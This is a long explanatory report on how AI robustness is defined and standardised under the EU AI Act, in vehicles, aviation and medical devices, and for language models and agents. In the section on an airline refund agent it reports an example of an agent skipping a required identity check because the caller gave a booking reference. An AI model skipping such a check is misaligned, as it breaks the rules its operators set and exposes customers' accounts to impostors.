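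The JRC's brief of October 2024 called for standards that apply across sectors and are also prescriptive enough for a provider to know what to do. These aims conflict if the standard sets numerical limits, because the right limit depends on the use, but they conflict much less if it prescribes how a provider must choose and justify its own limits. Such a standard could require every provider to name the changes it tested, set a minimum score in each domain and report the margin of error. The presumption of conformity would then protect a provider that followed the procedure properly, even if it chose a lenient limit, unless the standard also restricted that choice.

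### From one framework to Part 5

JTC 21 first planned to cover robustness in a single document, a trustworthiness framework that was to meet five of the Commission's ten requests, those on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) announced that a working draft had gone to national experts on 12 November 2024, with comments due by 10 December. The committee apparently lacked specialists in accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21* appealed "urgently" for experts in both.

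By May 2025 the committee had split the framework in two, with accuracy and robustness in Part 2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German national standards body, described "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. Such a method could have partly reconciled the JRC's two aims.

Part 2 was well advanced by the following winter. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that experts had settled the remaining requests for changes on 28 and 30 January. The draft was due to go to the Commission and then to public enquiry, when national bodies vote and comment.

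Instead, the committee reorganised the series. The draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026 and covered only logging. In July, Portail Qualité listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN then recorded two new projects, one on accuracy and one on robustness, both begun on 4 August 2026.

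| Subject | Place in the series in 2025 | Place since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Part 1 | Part 1 |
| Transparency | Part 1 | Part 2 |
| Human oversight | Part 1 | Part 3 |
| Accuracy | Part 2 | Part 4 |
| Robustness | Part 2 | Part 5 |

DIN's entry for Part 5 gives no reason for the change, no stage and no expected date. An article in The European Files about JTC 21's work says that some topics, such as trustworthiness, still lack maturity or scientific consensus, which makes requirements hard to define. That could explain a slow draft, but it does not show why the committee moved robustness out of Part 2. The experts had a text in January 2026 and may well be reusing it, so the new start date does not mean that they are starting again.

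The new numbering has made the robustness standard easy to confuse with another document. DIN lists a draft of Part 2 for January 2027 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document on transparency. A provider that ordered it for the title would probably receive the wrong draft.

The published descriptions also no longer include the method for adapting requirements to particular uses. The abstract of Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and describes the document as not specific to any sector. An abstract is short, so the method may still be in the full text. If it has been removed from Part 5 as well, the standard will be closer to the purely horizontal kind that Tamponi and colleagues criticise. They propose layered standards that would take account of the use, the data and the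 model.

### Faster procedures and later deadlines

In October 2025, with the August 2026 deadline approaching, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations behind JTC 21, adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also decided that a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the final vote, with any comments from the enquiry left for the next version.

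Skipping the vote saves time, but it can leave known faults in a published standard. Suppose a national body noticed that a robustness draft had the same weakness as ISO/IEC's rule on performance drops, under which the worse of two speech recognisers can pass while the better one fails. If enough countries had approved the draft anyway, the fault would remain in the first edition. The Commission could decline to cite that edition, but if it did cite it, providers could rely on the faulty rule until the committee finished a second edition.

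The shortcut did not help the first standard that needed it, the quality-management draft prEN 18286, which failed its enquiry in January 2026. According to ETUC, too few countries were in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft attracted 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records. At the end of October, CEN-CENELEC still described the work on harmonised standards for the Act as in its "final stretch".

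Legislators dealt with the delay by moving the deadlines. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties for systems in the Annex III areas now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists that month as the point when the Act takes full effect. An employer's promotion software must therefore comply about eight months before the pneumonia classifier.

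Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, considers the changes more cosmetic than real, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time. For robustness, the extra time is useful if the committee uses it to finish the standard, but the schedule will be tight. The quality-management standard took more than five months from the end of its enquiry to adoption. At the same pace, an enquiry on Part 5 would have to close by late June 2027 for adoption before 2 December. Even then, the Commission would have no time to assess and cite the standard, and providers would have no time to apply it.

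On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform of standard-setting. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. If that time is counted from the Commission's request in May 2023, four years would end in May 2027, in time for the new deadline, and six years would end in May 2029.

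The proposal, which is not yet law, would also set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. It would let companies use interim results to support a claim of conformity, so a provider might be able to rely on an unfinished robustness document. That would help with timing, but the committee could still change the test after companies had designed their products around it. Meanwhile, CEN and CENELEC have approved a faster type of document of their own, the European Agile Specification, and the European Ombudsman has pressed for more openness in how the AI standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

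### What the Spanish guide tells a provider to do

A provider preparing for December 2027 can already use EN 18286 to organise its work and the ISO/IEC 24029 series to design tests. The most direct help with Article 15 is AESIA's guide, revised on 10 December 2025. It grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme in which companies try out the Act's requirements with the authorities. The guide is not binding, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. AESIA meant it as a stopgap until the harmonised standards arrive. It names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for accuracy and robustness, but that number is now used for transparency.

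AESIA ties robustness to the system's intended purpose and breaks it into five properties. Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability match the expected behaviours in ISO/IEC's draft. The fifth property, reliability, is the consistency of repeated results. The provider picks the properties that matter for its system. For an AI-controlled insulin pump, AESIA singles out sensitivity, because the dose must stay within the manufacturer's limits however the inputs vary.

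The assessment follows much the same six steps as the workflow in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series, and the provider repeats them until the system reaches the goal.

This repetition is sensible during development, but it weakens the final result as evidence. Suppose a system is not robust enough but has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the provider tests it ten times on fresh data without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A provider could avoid the problem by keeping one set of data for a single final test and reporting how many attempts came before it.

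AESIA works through two examples. In the first, a system sorts complaints into true and false reports, and the worst error is to dismiss a true one. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, then makes altered copies of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad Spanish vocabulary. The provider then studies how much the system's output differs between each original and its copies.

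The test is easy to run and could reveal a system that reacts to a few keywords. But random substitution produces sentences that nobody would write, and it can change what a complaint means. If one of the ten words is "no", the copy may mean the opposite of the original, and a system that correctly changed its output would be rated less robust than one that kept it the same. The test also provides little evidence about how the system would perform in a different domain, such as complaints from another region or about a type of fraud that appeared after the provider collected its data.

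The second example is a system that recommends employees for promotion. The design team chooses four properties, sets a threshold for each and prepares test data that it did not use in training. It decides that no suitable formal method exists, so it relies on statistical and empirical tests. This is realistic, but it fits poorly with AESIA's general advice that providers of high-risk systems should verify both local and global robustness. A global property must hold for every valid input, which only a proof can establish. AESIA qualifies the advice by referring to the state of the art for each type of model, so the provider could presumably explain that no such proof is feasible yet.

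The guide also covers the period after the sale. The provider should give deployers dashboards that show all the robustness metrics, and ways to report outputs or disturbances outside the documented limits. If the system can no longer meet a documented guarantee, the provider has to fix the system or, if that is impossible, update the documentation and notify the deployers. Staff need enough training to recognise when the system is getting worse. A hospital with such a dashboard might discover that its new scanner had worsened the pneumonia classifier's performance, but the dashboard could show a fall in accuracy only after doctors had confirmed enough diagnoses to compare with the classifier's answers.

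### Stopping outside the intended domain

AESIA distinguishes between unfamiliar inputs inside and outside the system's domain. Inside the domain, the system should stay accurate on inputs absent from the training and validation data. AESIA gives the example of a speech recogniser whose developer uses data varied enough for it to handle accents, background noise and technical vocabulary. Outside the domain, a high-risk system should be able to detect that it has left the conditions set by its intended purpose. Where the provider cannot guarantee robustness, the system must be ready to interrupt its operation in a controlled way.

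The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 is instead meant to show buyers how well a German speech recogniser would do with Austrian speakers. Under AESIA's approach, if Austrian German is outside the declared domain, the recogniser should detect the difference and perhaps pass the call to a person.

Detection works only if the system can recognise the changes that matter. Zech and colleagues' network could identify which hospital an image came from, but it had trained on images from both sites. A monitor for unfamiliar hospitals would have no such examples. A monitor that reacted to every new hospital would also make the classifier impossible to sell to other hospitals, even those where the classifier worked well.

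False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays a day, and a faulty scanner spoils five of them. A monitor that catches all five but wrongly stops 2% of the other 495 will raise about 15 alarms, ten of them false. If two in three alarms are false, staff may start to ignore all of them. The provider therefore has to set limits for both the monitor and the classifier, and test both.

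Even so, requiring a system to stop whenever it leaves its declared domain would discourage providers from declaring a narrow domain to make testing easier. They can do this if the system is tested only inside that domain. But a product that also had to stop outside a narrow domain would be less useful to customers, so the provider would have a commercial reason to test it on more hospitals or more accents.

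## How do standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices handle unfamiliar conditions?

AESIA's advice that a system should recognise when it has left its domain and stop safely reflects established practice in transport. Manufacturers list the conditions in which a product is meant to work, gather evidence that it works in them, and build in ways to detect when it has left them. Medical regulators use a looser version of this approach. The approach gives testers something definite to check without a general definition of robustness, but it also lets a manufacturer deal with an unfamiliar condition by leaving it off the list.

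### From a list of conditions to a safe stop

Engineers call the list an operational design domain (ODD). It is a more detailed version of the intended domain, with a range for each condition that matters. An invented driverless shuttle between a railway station and a university might have this ODD:

- a mapped route of 4 km
- speeds up to 40 km/h
- daylight
- dry roads or light rain
- visibility of at least 150 metres

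Engineers turn the list into test scenarios. In one, a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of the shuttle, which is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. Suppose it takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 17.9 metres

so it stops in time. On a wet road, where it slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 26.1 metres and hits the pedestrian. At 30 km/h it would need 15.7 metres, so the engineers could lower the speed limit in rain. They would then repeat the scenario with children, cyclists and low sun, partly to check that the shuttle detects the person at all, which the calculation takes for granted.

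One morning, fog cuts visibility to 100 metres. A monitor has to detect this, and the shuttle has to reach a "minimal risk condition", which in automated driving usually means a stable stop that keeps the risk of a crash low. If the nearest safe stopping place is 200 metres away and the shuttle slows to 20 km/h, it will drive through the fog for 36 seconds. So even a vehicle that must stop when it leaves its ODD has to work outside it for a while, and the engineers need to test it in fog too.

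### Road vehicles: known and unknown hazards

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. But a shuttle can injure someone while every part works as designed, for example because its vision system fails to recognise a person carrying a large umbrella. As Putzer and Wozniak explain, ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which arise because a function doesn't perform well enough, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse.

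ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The pedestrian on the wet road was a known hazardous scenario, and the lower speed limit made it safe. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because nobody can write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of. Manufacturers look for them by driving long distances, varying simulations and studying incidents, and then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

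The distance driven without a hazardous event gives a rough upper limit on that risk. To show with 95% confidence that such events occur less than once every ten million kilometres, a manufacturer needs about 30 million kilometres without one. The result applies only to the software version tested and to a similar mix of roads and weather. Under the standard, the manufacturer decides what rate is acceptable.

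ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI components. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the component, shows that the component's data fit the conditions it will meet, and assembles the evidence into an argument that it is safe. For example, if the shuttle's vision network had to detect pedestrians 30 metres away in rain, the manufacturer would have to show that enough test images contain pedestrians in rain, and set and justify a limit on how often the network may miss one.

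UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The shuttle's case might claim that fog does not create an unacceptable risk. That claim would rest on narrower claims that the monitor detects fog and that the shuttle can reach a stopping place before visibility becomes too poor. UL 4600 lists many hazards and common mistakes for the case to address, but it sets no fixed set of tests or pass mark. An independent assessor reviews the case.

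The manufacturer also has to track indicators that could show the argument is wrong. If the case is based on the monitor missing one foggy trip in a thousand and the records show ten, the argument has failed, even if no accident has happened. Such tracking is an advantage over a single test before sale. But a well-written case can still omit the condition that matters, and catching the omission then depends on the assessor.

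### Aviation: covering the whole domain

In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operating conditions of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component. For a camera that helps a pilot land, the component's ODD might add brightness, contrast and blur from vibration to the system's conditions. Experts review the list for completeness. The applicant must then check the model's stability throughout the ODD and its robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. EASA also wants tests on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs.

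In flight, the system must monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and match the distribution specified in its operational design domain (ODD). Checking the distribution matters because a hundred misty landings could each fall within the permitted range even if mist was far more common than the applicant had assumed.

An operational design domain (ODD) is hard to cover completely because its conditions combine. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) notes that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage. Ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, produce 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. Engineers can leave out impossible combinations and group similar ones, but they have to defend those choices. EASA expects the ODD's parameters to come from industry standards,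 but the aviation industry's main standard for machine learning is still a draft.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on the gap G between a model's error rate in training and its error rate in use. One version it cites is

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With a million images, a d of 100,000 and a δ of 5%, the bound is 0.55, so a model with a 1% error rate in training might have an error rate of up to 56% in use. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 12 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test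 images are enough for a margin of one percentage point. Both calculations assume that the data in use come from the same distribution as the sample, so neither bounds the error rate at an unfamiliar airport.

The industry's own standard will have a narrow scope at first. SAE International, an engineering body, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, are writing it together. According to their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It will also exclude aircraft components that need design assurance at level A or B, the two highest. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the text as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information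 is due in June 2027.

EASA's guidance is not yet binding either. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA gave Asian and Pacific regulators a list of its recent work, which did not include the second proposal (EASA, 2026). In June, EASA proposed a new issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August.

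### Medical devices: new sites and planned changes

A medical device's nearest equivalent to an ODD is its intended use, which specifies the patients, the condition and often the equipment. The pneumonia classifier's intended use might be detecting pneumonia in frontal chest X-rays of adults from digital scanners. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include using data that represent the intended patients and keeping test data independent of training data.

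The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued more detailed draft guidance the same month. It recommends that manufacturers test on data representative of the intended patients and report results both overall and for relevant subgroups. A classifier like the one Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals would look much weaker if its maker had to report the result from Indiana separately. FDA reviewers judge whether the evidence is good enough for the particular use, and the agency sets no general limit on how far the score may drop between sites.

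The FDA also lets manufacturers plan for conditions that change after sale. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the classifier's maker might plan to retrain it whenever a hospital buys a new type of scanner, and to release the new version only if its AUC stays above 0.80 at each of ten outside hospitals.

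The plan fixes the threshold before the new model exists, so the manufacturer cannot choose one that suits the result. This safeguard works less well if the manufacturer tests version after version on the same ten hospitals, because the best of many scores is partly luck. A plan could address that by requiring fresh test data, but it cannot cover a change nobody foresaw, such as a new disease.

Departures from the intended use are harder to control. An "adults only" label does not stop a hospital from running the classifier on a child's X-ray. The software could check the patient's recorded age and reject the image, but many relevant differences, such as how a hospital positions its patients, may not appear in any record.

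### Two German approaches to open environments

The German rules for "autonomous/cognitive systems", VDE-AR-E 2842-61, come closest to naming cognitive AI. Putzer and Wozniak, who describe the approach behind the rules, argue that existing safety standards implicitly assume a closed environment. The approach therefore adds a design stage before ordinary engineering. In this stage, the development team describes the users, the surroundings and how people and the system will share the work, because most hazards come from putting a system into an environment rather than from the system alone.

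For the AI component, developers follow a "blueprint", a template process for a particular type of AI. This process should produce the component and a confidence level, λ_AI, modelled on hardware failure rates. Engineers can estimate a hardware failure rate by running many copies of a part, because the copies wear out at different times. The analogy with AI is weak because copies of a neural network all fail on the same inputs, so running more of them on one route reveals little about another route. Putzer and Wozniak acknowledge that λ_AI must be calculated differently, but their paper does not provide a method. An assessor could check that a developer followed the blueprint and still have no sound basis for λ_AI.

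Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) give more practical instructions in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for developers and auditors from the Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis (IAIS). They ask developers to define an "application boundary", the level of disturbance up to which the AI should still work. Robustness concerns disturbances inside that boundary. Beyond it, the system should detect inputs it cannot handle and respond safely. For example, a voice assistant addressed in a language it does not know should not mistake the words for an order to buy something.

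Inside the boundary, the developer must supplement laboratory tests with generalisation tests on the finished application, with the AI component installed and working, under changed input distributions and other disturbances. These tests can expose problems that testing the component alone would miss, such as a camera that vibrates once it is on the vehicle. The developer chooses the target values and must justify them.

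Poretschkin and colleagues also describe a useful test for the detector. The developer splits the data into structurally different parts, treats one as unfamiliar, retrains the AI on the rest, and checks whether the detector flags the part left out. For the X-ray classifier, this would mean holding out one hospital's X-rays to test the detector as well as the diagnosis. A detector that flags these X-rays may still miss those from another unfamiliar hospital.

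| Document | Status | Left to the manufacturer or assessor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Full standard since 2022 | Acceptable risk and how to search for unknown hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification since December 2024 | Performance required of the AI component |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Tests, limits and whether the argument is convincing |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance since March 2024, with a new issue proposed | Conditions in the ODD and robustness limits |
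| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Not final |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final since December 2024 | Changes, tests and limits, subject to FDA review |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | German application rule, in several parts | Choice of blueprint and confidence in the component |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Institute's guideline, in English since 2023 | Application boundary and target values |

### Evidence from the road

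Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that a vehicle can be safe within a limited domain. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same areas. They reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Such crashes are rare, so the figure is uncertain. Waymo also chose where and when its cars drove, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of limiting the domain from the effect of good technology.

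An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a fallback can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over to get out of the traffic, dragging her about six metres. The safest response was to stay still, although pulling over is sensible after many collisions. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

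Aviation has less experience to draw on. In *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. Good results from these systems would be limited evidence about how well an AI would handle flying the aircraft itself.

### Does leaving out the unfamiliar count as robustness?

A fair objection to this approach is that it excludes unfamiliar conditions instead of making the system robust to them. EASA's concept paper allows a component's ODD to be narrower than the conditions for the whole system, which limits the design to conditions where the model performs well enough. If the shuttle failed its tests in rain, the manufacturer could remove rain from the list and pass without making the shuttle any better at driving in rain.

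Rueß (2022) argues in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that current safety engineering handles only deterministic systems in well-defined settings and usually relies on a human to take over. He concludes that it cannot support certifying systems that learn and act in unpredictable surroundings. The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 partly supports his view, since it excludes both the most critical aircraft components and models that keep learning.

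Defenders of these standards can reply that detecting an unfamiliar condition and responding safely is a form of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote's four-part account supports this reply, because it lets a tester choose what should stay stable. A shuttle that stops in fog is not robust to fog if the target is the number of completed trips, but it may be if the target is the number of injuries.

But the reply holds only if the detector and the fallback work. Suppose the shuttle makes a million trips, of which 20,000 run into conditions outside its ODD. The monitor catches 95% of these and misses 1,000. If one in a hundred of the missed trips ends in an accident, there will be ten accidents. The other 980,000 trips, at one accident per million, add about one more. Most of the accidents would come from the 2% of trips that run into conditions outside the ODD, so more testing inside the ODD would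 hardly reduce the danger. A monitor that caught 99.9% would cut the ten accidents to 0.2 on average. But the shuttle would make almost 20,000 emergency stops, and if one in 10,000 of those caused an accident, the stops would add about two.

Sometimes there is no safe way to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical machines, notes that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Rueß describes a robotic co-pilot that might face an unforeseen emergency with no chance of an orderly handover to the human pilot. Such systems have to keep working in unfamiliar conditions, at least until they reach a safer state. The approach also depends on listing the conditions of use, which is much harder for a general-purpose assistant.

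For a shuttle or an X-ray classifier, the defenders are right about safety if the manufacturer tests detection and fallback as thoroughly as normal operation. But their argument doesn't address the needs of a buyer who has to have the service in fog. A standard could at least make the exclusions visible by requiring manufacturers to report how often the product stops or refuses to work in typical use. If the university were choosing between two shuttles with the same accident rate, it would want to know beforehand that one cancels 2% of its trips and the other 20%.

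## What would robustness mean for language models and agents?

The maker of a driverless shuttle can list the roads and weather in which it should work, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose assistant. A language model responds to whatever people type, and an agent built on one can also search the web, run programs and change records, often over hundreds of steps. Researchers have measured how consistently these systems behave when the wording, tools or surroundings change. Their results are useful, but each study covers a small set of changes, and some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened in conditions the developer had never tested.

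### Where the definitions break down

Reliability engineers ask how likely a system is to work without failure for a given time under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this measure is hard to apply to agents. It is often unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by unsafe steps. Agents also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed, so there is no fixed mix of demands from which to calculate a failure rate. The software and data around them keep changing too.

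Definitions of robustness that rely on a system's intended domain are hard to apply to general-purpose assistants. If a developer declares that an assistant is for any question in any language, almost nothing lies outside its intended domain, which leaves no inputs for testing out-of-distribution robustness. A narrower declaration would formally restore the distinction between inputs inside and outside the domain, but people would still use the assistant for tasks the declaration excludes.

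Language also has no natural measure of a small change. "Cancel my outbound flight" and "Cancel my return flight" differ by one word but should lead to different results. "Please refund my ticket" and "I'd like my money back for the trip" share only the word "my" but should lead to the same result. Counting changed words would treat the first pair as close and the second as far apart, the opposite of what a tester needs. Testers therefore compare meanings, using a person or another language model as the judge.

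An X-ray either shows pneumonia or doesn't, but two good replies to a complaint may have no sentences in common. Rabanser and colleagues point out that users of a brainstorming tool want variety. Requiring the same output every time would be a mistake in such cases, so the tester has to judge the quality of each answer, and that judgment can also be wrong.

It is also hard to know which data are unfamiliar to a model, because the training sets are enormous and the leading companies keep much of their training process secret. Rabanser and colleagues saw some abilities improve from one generation of models to the next but could not confirm whether the companies had trained for them. Rewording a public test question is one way to look for memorised answers. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models lost accuracy on reworded questions,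 and interprets the loss partly as a sign of memorisation. But a model that had never seen the questions might also do worse on the new wording, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model memorised the answers.

Agents add the problem of accumulating errors. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 37% for 100 steps. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired error rises to about 90%. Recovery can therefore matter more than getting every step right, and a test of single answers does not measure it. ISO/IEC's draft allows statistical tests of reachability (where an agent's actions can lead) only for systems with a small enough range of outputs, which rules out most agents of this kind.

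### One refund request, blank by blank

These difficulties are smaller for an agent with a narrow job. Suppose an airline uses one to handle cancellations. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent has to check who is asking, find the booking, apply the airline's rules, get the customer's confirmation and pay the right amount. A tester can try to specify what must stay the same, and under which changes.

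A distinction from Sifakis helps with the "of what". He separates transient goals, which an agent reaches and sets aside, from invariant goals, which it must respect throughout. Paying this refund is a transient goal, while never opening an account before checking the customer's identity is an invariant one. For the "to what", *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists four kinds of change: deliberate attacks, failures of the infrastructure, different operating environments and different wordings of the instructions. A specification might look like this, with invented limits:

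| What must hold steady | Under which changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The right refund goes to the right customer | Rewording, typos, a second language | Correct for at least 95% of requests in each condition |
| The right refund goes to the right customer | The booking database times out or returns its fields in a new order | At least 93% correct |
| The identity check comes before access to the account | All of the above, and customers who press the agent to skip it | At most one miss in 10,000 requests |
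| The decision on a given request | None: the tester repeats the request five times | Same decision all five times for at least 98% of requests |
| The wording of the reply | Any | None, if the reply is accurate and polite |

Outcomes and rules need separate rows because an agent can reach the right outcome while breaking a rule. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no one was harmed, but someone who had guessed the reference could have changed the booking the same way.

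Some changes should alter the agent's decision. If the airline extends its refund period from 24 to 48 hours, a customer who cancels after 30 hours should now get a refund. A tester who counted every changed decision as a failure would reward an agent that ignored the new rule.

Even "the right refund" can be hard to determine. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a well-known set of simulated customer-service tasks. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. On the remaining tasks, the agents' measured accuracy was much higher. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, because some confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

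The exercise works for the airline because it has written rules and records of what the agent did. It would be much harder for an assistant advising someone on whether to sue their landlord. No database contains the right answer, competent lawyers might disagree, and the tester would have to decide which disagreements were acceptable before measuring any drop in performance.

### The same question in other words

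Researchers have studied rewording more than most other changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. They used a language model to write new versions of each question and threw out any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. That model and a second one then checked that the meaning had not changed. The researchers also turned off the random sampling that normally makes a model's answers vary.

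Rewording the questions changed average accuracy little, typically by 0 to 5 percentage points. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of one set of maths problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. But results on individual questions were much less stable. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was half a percentage point higher when scored by its most common result across the wordings instead of its result on the original. Yet those two results differed for 16% of the questions, and at least two wordings led to different results for 31%. The highest figures across all the models and tests were 23% and 47%.

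On those questions, GPT-3.5 would therefore pass a test that limits the fall in average accuracy, like the performance-drop test in ISO/IEC's draft. The draft's targeted test, which counts the cases that fail after a change, would detect more of the problem. Its result is more relevant to a customer who asks a question once, in one wording.

The figures for conflicting results are probably somewhat too high, because some new versions may have changed the question. Human annotators agreed with the checks on meaning for 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the data set. If each question had five new versions and 5% of them changed the question, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty version. Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks, so faulty versions are unlikely to explain most of the effect. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because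 GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 were among the newest and neither is current. Rabanser and colleagues tested more recent models and found that the latest were generally a little less sensitive to rewording than older ones.

Other alterations can have larger effects. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by as much as 76 points. They also cite GSM-Symbolic, a test in which irrelevant clauses in maths problems made results vary widely. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five rewordings of each question from a range of public tests and also found limited robustness. If memorisation were the main cause, scores should drop more on older tests, which models have had more opportunity to see in training. The results showed this trend, but it was not statistically significant.

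### The same task, five times

An agent can also give different results when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. They also asked each agent how confident it was.

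To measure whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently, they calculated

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of the five runs in which the agent completed task t. Five successes out of five count as 1, four as 0.36 and three as 0.04. Suppose one agent always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance on every task. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second about 0.71 on average. The airline could send the first agent's difficult tasks to a person. With the second, it would not know which requests to send.

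*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of tasks that an agent completes in every run. Over five runs, the first invented agent would score 90% and the second 59%. An agent that failed every task in every run would score 0% on this measure but get a perfect C.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across models released over 24 months. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions across runs but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools and new data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, which is surprising because a broken tool seems more serious.

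The evidence for a general lag is suggestive but not strong. With only 26 airline tasks, each task is worth 3.8 percentage points, and running each one five times doesn't increase the number of different tasks. The researchers connected the models to tools in only one way on each set of tasks, and another way might have given different results. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which several later releases have overtaken.

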